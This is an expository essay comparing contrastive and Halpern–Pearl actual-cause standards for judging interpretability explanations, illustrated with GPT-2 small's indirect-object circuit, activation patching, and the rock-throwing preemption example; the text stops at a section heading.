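# Contrastive and actual-cause standards for interpretability explanations

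## Models, components and the tests run on them

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Some explanations score the words of a prompt by how much each contributed to the answer, and others trace the answer through the model's internal parts. Two standards for judging these explanations are easy to confuse. Under the contrastive standard, an explanation answers the question of why the model produced one output rather than another. The philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton developed this view. Under the actual-cause standard, an explanation is a claim about what caused the output on a particular occasion. The best-known account of such claims is a family of definitions by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

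One small example can illustrate both standards. The language model GPT-2 small continues the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its small version is tiny compared with current models. But the task is easy to state, the model is good at it, and researchers have studied few language model behaviours as much.

### From prompt to logits

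A language model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by looking the token up in a table and adding a second vector that encodes its position. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, the vector for token t at position i is

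x_i = W_E[t_i] + p_i

This is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total for each token. Every later part of the model takes the current total as input and adds its output to it.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer makes two such additions. The first comes from its 12 attention heads and the second from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network):

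x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position i, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at position i and all earlier positions, and converts the results into weights A_ij that sum to 1. It then adds up transformed copies of those vectors in these proportions:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · (x_j W_V W_O)

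A head "attends" to position j when the weight A_ij is large. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from that position. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector x at that position by one matrix, applies a non-linear function σ, and multiplies the result by another matrix: MLP(x) = σ(x W_in) W_out.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. (Most layers also rescale their inputs, a step that the formulas above leave out.)

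Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs added there. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head contributed. The heads still depend on one another, because a head in a later layer computes its output from what earlier heads have added.

### Scores for words, circuits of components

An attribution method scores the things that might have contributed to an output, most often the words of the prompt. For the sentence about the store, such a method might give "Mary" a high score, the second "John" a middling one and "store" almost nothing. LIME, a well-known method, changes the input and records what happens to the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIME intervenes on the input variables and never on the model's internals,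 whereas current work is mostly about which internal components are responsible.

A circuit answers the second kind of inquiry, which asks how a model computes its answer. One can draw a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges show which component's output feeds into which. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Two models could have identical scores for every word of a prompt and still compute the answer differently, and only a circuit would show the difference. The two kinds of inquiry overlap somewhat, since researchers can also score components the way they score words, and many circuit studies begin by doing so.

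### Logit difference, ablation and patching

Any test of a component needs a number that stands for the model's behaviour. In this task the usual choice is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Under the softmax formula, the probability of "Mary" divided by the probability of "John" equals e raised to the logit difference. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures can both be correct, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" while ranking some third token above both.

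Let a be the original prompt, a′ an altered prompt, and M a component, such as a head. M(a) is the component's activation, or output, when the model runs on a. Y(a) is the logit difference on a, and Y(a, m) is the logit difference on a when the experimenter forces M's output to be m.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the loss:

ablation effect = Y(a) − Y(a, m₀)

Zero ablation sets m₀ to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues preferred the mean, arguing that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the usual output as a kind of constant. Their reference sentences had three unrelated names instead of two names with one repeated. An average over the original kind of sentence would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, so the ablation would have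 left in place part of what it was meant to remove.

Activation patching swaps in the component's output from another prompt instead. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activation, runs the model on the second prompt, and overwrites the component's output with the saved value. There are two directions, for which Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give compact formulas:

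noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising puts an activation from a run on an altered prompt into the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this as a test of whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts an original activation into the altered run, which they describe as a test of whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They warn that the two tests are not symmetric, and that one can identify components the other misses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results also depend on how the experimenter alters the prompt.

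### The circuit for the store sentence

The task of completing the store sentence is called indirect object identification. "Mary" is the indirect object of the second clause, and "John" is its subject. Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names. They observed that the task can be solved in three steps: find the names that have occurred, discard any that occurred twice, and output the one that remains. They claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads implement roughly this procedure, and sorted those heads into seven groups. The labels in the table give layer and head, both counted from zero.

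| Group | Heads | Role in the store sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same job by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
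| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | eight heads | Copy the name when researchers knock out the name movers |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. It is good for the name movers, which on average place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the duplicate token and induction heads, the researchers listed checks they had not had time to run. They also left the MLPs largely unexamined, though knocking out every MLP after the first layer leaves the model unable to do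 the task.

Wang and colleagues' test of the four S-inhibition heads is an example of noising. Here a is the original sentence, and a′ is a version in which the two people swap roles, so that Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer. They ran the model on sentences of the first kind but replaced the four heads' output with their output on the second kind. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, a noising effect of 6.71. With the prompt unchanged, "John" now had a higher logit than "Mary", by about as much as "Mary" had led before.

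As a test of the whole circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it and found that 87% of the original logit difference survived.

That work came early in the field's history and studied a model that was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones at the time, but the circuit is still in use. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, note that it became a reference for judging automated methods of circuit discovery and that the task is now part of an interpretability benchmark. They run their new test on the circuit, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues do with theirs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, introduce their method with the same sentence about Mary, John and the store. The task is convenient because its right answer is a single token, its templates vary in controlled ways,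 and there is a published account to compare new results with. Larger models may work differently. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected its output did not attend to either name.

### Networks as structural causal models

Ablation and patching are interventions, and the general theory of interventions based on structural causal models fits neural networks unusually well. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that relate them. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each of which has an equation that determines its value from other variables. To intervene on a variable X is to replace its equation with X = x and leave every other equation unchanged. If the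 variables form no loops, each setting of the exogenous variables yields exactly one solution, found by working through the equations in order.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a network small enough to write out in full. It computes the larger of two positive numbers, X₁ and X₂, with three hidden ReLU units. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

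H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)

H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)

H₃ = ReLU(X₁ + X₂)

Z = ½(H₁ + H₂ + H₃)

With inputs 5 and 3, the hidden units take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output Z is 5. If the first hidden equation is replaced with H₁ = 0, the other hidden units keep their values and Z falls to 4. This intervention is a zero ablation of H₁.

GPT-2 small is a larger causal model of the same kind. Its exogenous variables are the prompt tokens, and its endogenous variables are the activations. The equations are the arithmetic of the heads, MLPs and residual stream, with the trained weights as constants. Earlier layers never depend on later ones, so there are no loops. Mueller and colleagues say that a model's computation graph is by definition the full causal graph from input to output. Geiger and colleagues say that in a network, unlike in weather, brains or economies, researchers can measure and manipulate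 every low-level variable with perfect precision, and in that sense already know all the causal facts at that level.

Disputes about causes usually arise at least partly because people don't know the equations that govern a system. Here the equations are known, and the open question is which of the many known facts belong in an explanation. People don't come to understand a model by reading its weights, and the equations don't determine which variables an explanation should use, so someone has to choose them, whether single neurons, whole heads or groups of heads.

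The simplest rule for picking out causes in such a model is the but-for test, under which something is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test is standard in law. In the employment-discrimination case *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", and added that events often have several but-for causes. In Halpern's formal version, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting X to some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome.

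In the small network, H₁ = 2 is a but-for cause of Z being at least 5, because setting H₁ to 0 lowers Z to 4. H₂ = 0 is not a but-for cause, because a ReLU unit can't output a negative number, and any positive value would raise Z. If we keep the same equations and the same run but describe the outcome as Z being exactly 5, H₂ = 0 is also a but-for cause, because raising H₂ would change Z.

### Two questions about one output

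Halpern separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causation, such as the claim that one man's thirty years of smoking caused him to get cancer last year. Most of the figures above are general. A mean logit difference over 100,000 sentences describes how GPT-2 small tends to behave, and a head with a large average effect may have had little effect on a particular answer.

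Suppose that in a single run, the model is given the sentence about the store and outputs "Mary". We can ask why it output "Mary" rather than "John", which means asking what made the difference between the two names. We can also ask what caused "Mary", without mentioning an alternative, to find out which tokens and activations in this run brought about the output.

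## Contrastive why-questions in van Fraassen and Lipton

The question "Why did GPT-2 small output 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" includes an explicit alternative. Most why-questions leave their alternatives unstated, but Bas van Fraassen argued that they all have them. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

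Van Fraassen was responding to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had treated an explanation as an argument that uses laws of nature and particular facts to show that the thing to be explained was certain or at least likely to happen. *The Scientific Image* (1980), the book that contains van Fraassen's theory, discusses two well-known difficulties for this view. The first involves a flagpole 100 feet high with a shadow 75 feet long. Given the angle of the sun, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but only the first deduction seems to explain anything. The second involves paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. "He had untreated syphilis" looks like a good explanation of why a man has paresis, even though it gave no one reason to expect the disease.

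Van Fraassen thought that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact, and the context in which someone asks for the explanation. He thought philosophers had gone wrong by leaving out the context.

### The parts of a why-question

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve ate it, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back. "Because he was hungry" is a reasonable answer only to the last question. Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that is where the money is. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest was presumably asking something else.

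Van Fraassen identified a why-question with three things:

Q = ⟨P_k, X, R⟩

P_k is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives {P_1, P_2, …} that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. If someone asks why blood circulates through the body, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are different sorts of answer, and the context usually makes clear which sort the questioner wants. In another of his examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This reply is impudent if the father is wondering whether they are expecting company, but it is the answer he needs if the two of them are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

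The contrast class explains the puzzle about paresis. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has the disease when his brothers don't. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But that answer is useless if someone asks why the mayor has paresis just after a discussion of how every member of his country club has had untreated syphilis.

A direct answer to Q has the form

P_k, in contrast to the rest of X, because A

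This is true exactly when P_k is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true. It counts as a direct answer only if A bears the relation R to the topic and contrast class. Van Fraassen took the word "because" to signal only this relevance, not a claim about causes or about what would otherwise have happened. His example was getting out of bed at seven. If you want to know what led up to it, he can reply "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If you want to know his motive, the clatter still woke him, but it isn't the kind of reason you are asking for, so he would not say "because".

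A why-question therefore presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in its contrast class is true, and that at least one true proposition bears the relation R to the topic and contrast class. The question arises in a given context only if the background knowledge there, which van Fraassen called K, implies that the topic is the only true member of the contrast class and doesn't imply that the question has no true answer. Physicists can explain why a uranium atom decayed, but the question of why it decayed at that moment rather than a minute later clearly doesn't arise, because they believe there is no reason. The country-club case is less clear, because medical researchers may one day find out why some people with syphilis get paresis and others don't. By van Fraassen's definition, that question can arise without having a known answer.

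### How good is the answer?

An answer can meet all these conditions and still be poor. Van Fraassen proposed rating "because A" by how probable A is, how strongly A favours the topic over the other members of the contrast class, and how it compares with other available answers. To judge whether A favours the topic, we have to set aside part of our background knowledge K, because K includes the fact that the topic is true, which would make its probability 1 whatever A was. Van Fraassen said that context determines which part of K remains, but admitted that he could say little about how.

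An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. An answer then lowers the topic's probability to 0.09 and spreads the remaining 0.91 evenly over the other 999 outcomes. The topic is now about a hundred times as probable as any other outcome, whereas before the answer nine others were as probable as it was.

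One answer can also make another irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller proportion of women than of men, but only because more women apply to departments that admit few people of either sex. The history department rejected Janet. "Because she is a woman" seems to favour her rejection, but once we know which department she applied to, her sex makes no difference to the probability, so in statistical terms the department screens off her sex.

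Van Fraassen offered no formula for combining these considerations and said he was less confident in them than in the rest of the theory. He thought he did not need them to deal with the flagpole and paresis examples, because his definition of a why-question already resolved both.

### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen used the relevance relation to address the flagpole case. If context determines which deductions are explanatory, there should be some context in which a shadow explains the height of the object casting it. He wrote a short story describing such a context.

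The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, and complains about the long shadow of a nearby tower. The Chevalier explains the shadow by the tower's height. He built the tower in 1930 in honour of Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. Later that night, a maid gives the narrator a different account. She says the Chevalier had killed a servant he loved and vowed that at every sunset a shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In her account, the shadow explains the tower's height, because the tower had to be high enough to cast it over the terrace.

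Kitcher was not persuaded. In the maid's account, the builder's plan explains the height, along with the facts that he carried it out and the tower stayed up. The shadow's length is informative because we can infer the plan from it. We still cannot explain the height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the laws of optics, and the story does not show why. This objection seems right, since the Chevalier's wish came before the tower and helped to bring it about, whereas the shadow came afterwards. Even Cani (2016), who defends van Fraassen against most of Kitcher's criticisms in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem and did not solve it in its original form.

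### Can anything explain anything?

The lack of any restriction on R causes a worse problem. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that it leads to an "anything goes" theory. In logic a relation is just a set of pairs, or of longer sequences, so anybody can construct one that links whatever they like. Kitcher shows how to do it. Take any two true propositions A and B, and let

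X = {B, not-B}

R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}

This relation, R, holds only between A and the pair of B and its contrast class. Suppose B is "GPT-2 small output 'Mary'" and A is "OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019". The topic, B, is true, and the only other member of the contrast class, not-B, is false. A is also true, and it bears R to the topic and contrast class. If our background knowledge includes B and does not rule out A, the question arises, and its only direct answer is that the model output "Mary" because OpenAI released it in 2019.

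Van Fraassen wanted the definition to deal with the traditional problems before anyone rated answers. Calling the release date a very bad answer, because it does nothing to favour "Mary", would not meet that aim. Ratings would not help much with the flagpole anyway, since the length of the shadow makes the right height highly probable, as van Fraassen pointed out about a similar proposal.

A better reply draws on an earlier passage in van Fraassen's book, where he wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, Lloyd and Anderson (1993) follow the philosopher Alan Richardson in taking this to mean that context chooses only among factors that accepted science already recognises as relevant. They apply this reading to Kitcher and Salmon's other example, which asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963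 rather than on another date that year, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. An astrologer could answer with a true description of the positions of the stars and planets, but Lloyd and Anderson say that van Fraassen would reject the question because astrology is not an accepted science. Cani thinks the same restriction rules out Kitcher's artificial relation.

The restriction blocks both examples, but van Fraassen never wrote it into his formal definition, so his defenders are amending the theory as well as interpreting it. They also need to explain what makes a relation scientifically relevant, which Kitcher regards as the central task for any theory of explanation. Kitcher and Salmon argued that without a restriction almost anything explains almost anything, but that with one, theories can have an objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting the observable phenomena, which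 van Fraassen's empiricism doesn't allow.

Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out what is relevant only by consulting the theories they accept. If Jane accepts a biomedical theory on which smoking matters to lung cancer, she can explain why one member of a group developed the disease by saying that he smoked two packs a day. Dick, who thinks smoking is irrelevant, cannot reject the question because of what a tarot reader told him, but he could if he justifiably held a rival scientific theory. Lloyd and Anderson think van Fraassen and his realist critics would give the same advice in every such case. Cani similarly concludes that astral influence would count as relevant in a context where people accepted astrology as science.

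This is a plausible description of how people accept and reject explanations. It's less satisfying if we want to know whether an explanation is correct, because a whole community can accept a false theory. The difficulty is smaller for a neural network, because its equations hold whatever anyone believes, and we can require R to be causal dependence within the network. That excludes the release date as an explanation of "Mary" but still leaves a great many causes.

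### Lipton's difference condition

Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* addresses how to choose among the causes of an event when explaining it. Lipton begins by observing that a spark and oxygen both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event can also depend on who is asking. A peasant in India may blame a famine there on drought, while a World Health Organization official may blame the government for not storing enough food. Lipton suggests that they are asking different questions. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries.

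Under Lipton's difference condition, to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Suppose that Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones got the disease if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, the explanation fails because his history contains a corresponding event.

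Lipton modelled this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, an account of the controlled experiment. The method compares a case where an effect occurs with one where it does not. If the two cases share every possible cause except one, which is present only where the effect occurs, we may infer that it is a cause. An experimenter uses the method to find the unknown cause of a known effect, but in a contrastive explanation we may already know the causes and are choosing the one that made the difference.

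Lipton also uses the example of a race at high altitude. Johnson beats both Christie and Williams, and Johnson and Williams do particularly well at altitude while Christie does not. The altitude explains why Johnson rather than Christie won, but not why Johnson rather than Williams won, even though its contribution to Johnson's victory is the same in both comparisons.

Whether this example meets the difference condition depends on how we describe the cause, because all three men ran at the same altitude. If we describe it as "running at high altitude", something in Christie's history corresponds to it, and we would have to give up a good explanation. The example meets the condition if we describe the cause as the advantage Johnson gained from the altitude, which Williams also gained and Christie did not. Lipton acknowledges that he has no account of which descriptions of a cause are allowed.

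### Temple's conjunction and Lewis's counterfactual

In 1988 the philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "P rather than Q" is equivalent to "P and not-Q". If so, contrastive questions may not need a theory of their own. Lipton considers a related procedure he calls the exclusion model, in which we first explain P and then point out that P prevented Q. This cannot work for Smith and Jones, since Smith's illness did not protect Jones.

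Treating a contrast as a conjunction also fails when the fact and the foil exclude each other. Suppose only one runner can win. "Johnson won and Christie did not" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as "Johnson won", and so is "Johnson won and Williams did not". If explaining the contrast just meant explaining the conjunction, whatever explained Johnson's beating Christie would also explain his beating Williams, but the altitude explains only his beating Christie.

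David Lewis proposed instead that we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. His example was his trip to Monash University in 1979, when he might have gone to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. His wish to visit a place where he had good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends at Oxford too. The proposal also gives the right results for the race, because the altitude would have helped to cause a victory by Williams but not one by Christie.

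Lipton objects that the test is too easy to pass. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Similarly, Smith's syphilis passes Lewis's test even if both men had syphilis, because it would never have caused Jones's paresis.

Restating the test in terms of types of cause does not help either. Under the restated test, we may not cite an invitation if an invitation would also have caused the trip to Oxford. This handles the case where both Monash and Oxford invited Lewis. But if Lewis only ever went where he was invited, it also rules out the original explanation, in which only Monash invited him, because he would have needed an invitation to go to Oxford. The difference condition depends instead on whether Oxford actually sent one.

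| Proposed explanation | Is it good? | Exclusion model | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis; Jones had none | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Smith's syphilis; Jones had it too | No | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Monash's invitation; Oxford sent none | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Monash's invitation; Oxford sent one too | No | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
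| Altitude, for Johnson rather than Christie | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, if the cause is Johnson's advantage |
| Altitude, for Johnson rather than Williams | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, on the same description |

### What counts as a corresponding cause

Lipton acknowledged gaps in his proposal. Cambridge did not invite Lewis in 1979 either, but that absence is irrelevant to why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton had no general rule for deciding which absence matters, although this is usually clear in practice. He also left open whether the corresponding cause only has to be missing, or must also be something that would have helped bring about the foil. Real cases usually differ in several ways at once, and some of these differences may work against each other.

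Another problem is that sometimes there is no second case to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but this example involves only one thermometer on one occasion. The mercury's not falling has no separate history in which to look for a missing cause.

To deal with such cases, Lipton suggested adding a counterfactual element. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, we often want to know how Smith's past would have been different if he had not become ill. That question is vague, because there are many ways not to get a disease, but mentioning Jones makes it more definite. We hold Smith's past fixed wherever it resembles Jones's and ask what else would have had to be different. Likewise, if we explain India's famine by comparing India with other countries that also had a drought, we hold the drought fixed and are left with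 the missing food reserves. This lets us hold the similarities fixed without knowing what they all are. Lipton did not work the idea out in detail, though there is a formal version of contrastive explanation built on structural causal models.

### Foils that could have happened too

The word "rather" suggests that the fact and the foil cannot both happen. Some philosophers require this, but van Fraassen and Lipton did not. Van Fraassen requires the other members of the contrast class to be false, but the topic doesn't have to make them false. Smith and Jones could both have had paresis, and we can still ask why only Smith does. Lipton thought such questions sound as if they involve incompatible alternatives because Jones stands in for the possibility of Smith himself staying healthy.

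Allowing compatible foils makes it harder to say what counts as a sensible contrast. In *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, Khalifa points out that "2+2=4 rather than London is in Asia" has a true first part and a false second part, but nobody could explain it. Khalifa therefore requires that someone could reasonably have expected the foil in the same circumstances. For example, Copernicus's critics asked him why the stars appeared fixed rather than shifting in position over the year. The question was sensible because they thought the stars should shift if the Earth was moving. The requirement ties the choice of foil to hypotheses that people take seriously at the time, so, like van Fraassen's relevance relation, it depends to some extent on accepted belief.

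In interpretability, a foil can be incompatible or compatible with the fact. GPT-2 small cannot output both "Mary" and "John" as the next token in a single run, so those two are incompatible. But if we ask why the model output "Mary" on one prompt and not on another, the foil is compatible with the fact, because the model could have output "Mary" on both.

### Is every explanation contrastive?

In van Fraassen's theory, every why-question has a contrast class. This claim is trivial if the contrast class can be just {B, not-B}, as in Kitcher's construction, because any question about why something happened can then count as a question about why it happened rather than not. The more interesting claim is that explanations need a specific foil. Lipton claimed only that many why-questions are contrastive, and he thought the purpose of a specific foil was to make a vague question definite enough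 to answer.

The main argument against the stronger claim is that a complete explanation would not need a foil. If we could list conditions that were together sufficient for an event, we would have explained it without mentioning any alternative. On this view, contrasts matter only for partial explanations, where we have to decide which causes to mention.

Lipton gives two reasons to doubt that completeness would be enough. First, scientists' explanations often take for granted what the questioner wants explained. A standard derivation of why mercury rises in a thermometer assumes that the glass did not break, so it cannot explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass. Second, suppose your car is belching black smoke and God gives you a full list of sufficient conditions for the smoke. Many are also conditions of the car's running normally, and removing one of those might only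 stop the engine. To repair the car, you need to know why it is smoking rather than running normally. Van Fraassen goes further, arguing that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information but no explanations.

Lipton's second reason applies directly to language models. The prompt, the weights and the arithmetic of GPT-2 small are sufficient for its output on the store sentence, and they settle the contrast between "Mary" and every other token, but they don't single out any particular cause. This supports the modest conclusion that anyone who mentions only some of the causes needs a reason for choosing them. A foil can provide that reason, though other things may too. The example doesn't prove that a complete account isn't an explanation, since someone could insist that it is one, only too long to be useful.

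### A checklist for contrastive answers

The following list combines van Fraassen's conditions with Lipton's. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" should specify:

1. The fact P and the foil Q, or the whole contrast class if there are several alternatives.
2. The sort of reason wanted, such as an earlier event, a mechanism or a purpose.
3. What the answer compares: two outcomes that were possible in one case, or two separate cases. It should also be clear what the comparison holds fixed.
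4. The cause, described precisely enough to tell what would correspond to it in the history of the foil.

It should also satisfy these conditions:

5. P is true and Q is false.
6. The cited cause was present and was in fact a cause of P.
7. Nothing corresponding to it is present in the history of Q's not happening.
8. It favours P over Q once we have taken any other differences into account, and no better answer makes it irrelevant.

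## Actual causation in the Halpern–Pearl definitions

Lipton's difference condition requires us to cite a cause of the fact, so it assumes that we can already tell which events were causes. The but-for test can't always tell us, as a standard example in the literature on causation shows. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Neither throw passes the but-for test, because the bottle would have shattered from the other rock if either of them hadn't thrown. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle.

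Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. In overdetermination, two or more causes act at once and each would have been enough alone, as when both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. Neither throw passes the but-for test in either situation, but people judge the two differently. If the rocks hit together, both throws seem to be causes. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) mention a legal example of preemption, in which two fires are moving towards a house and one burns it down before the other arrives. They expect many juries to call the first fire the actual cause. GPT-2 small may contain something similar, since its backup name mover heads copy the name when researchers knock out the name movers.

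In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain depends on the one before. This proposal doesn't identify Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering. Her rock's hitting the bottle depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock's hitting, because Billy's rock would have hit instead. Halpern and Pearl use an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to show that a chain of causes isn't enough for causation either. Billy has a serious but nonfatal disease. A doctor treats him on Monday, so another doctor does not treat him on Tuesday. One dose of the medicine is harmless, but two would kill him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor not to treat Billy, which kept him alive. But Monday's treatment did not cause him to be alive, since he would have survived without it. So even if we trace a network's output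 back through a series of causes, we can't conclude that the earliest of them caused the output.

### Equations for the two throws

The standard model of the story has five variables. Each is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- ST: Suzy throws.
- BT: Billy throws.
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle.
- BH: Billy's rock hits the intact bottle.
- BS: the bottle shatters.

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the equations are

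SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

The exogenous variables, whose values together make up the context, determine whether the children throw. Here both do, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. The equations then give SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. The equation for BH distinguishes the two children because, under it, Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't.

### The three conditions

The version of the definition that Halpern published in 2015 is the simplest. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

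- **AC1.** X = x and φ both occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ for X, such that φ does not occur if we set X to x′ and hold W at w.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W are the witness. Holding them fixed stops them from compensating when we change X. W can be empty, and then AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

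### The verdicts on Suzy and Billy

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and we hold BH at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy doesn't throw, and we hold BH at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so her throw meets AC1. If we set only ST to 0, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so BH was 0. If we hold BH at 0 and set ST to 0, nothing hits the bottle and it survives. Suzy's throw therefore meets AC2, with BH as the witness. It also meets AC3, because ST is a single variable and has no smaller part to test, so her throw is an actual cause.

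Billy's throw also meets AC1. To meet AC2, it would need a witness under which the bottle survives when BT is 0. The variables we can hold fixed are ST, SH and BH, with actual values 1, 1 and 0. Whichever of them we hold fixed, SH stays at 1 and the bottle shatters, so his throw is not a cause.

It isn't part of a larger cause either. To save the bottle we would have to change ST or SH, and each of those is a cause without Billy's throw, so AC3 would remove BT from the set. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, accordingly list exactly two causes of the shattering: Suzy's throw and her rock's hitting the bottle. (They leave out the shattering itself, which formally counts as its own cause.)

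### What the witness may be

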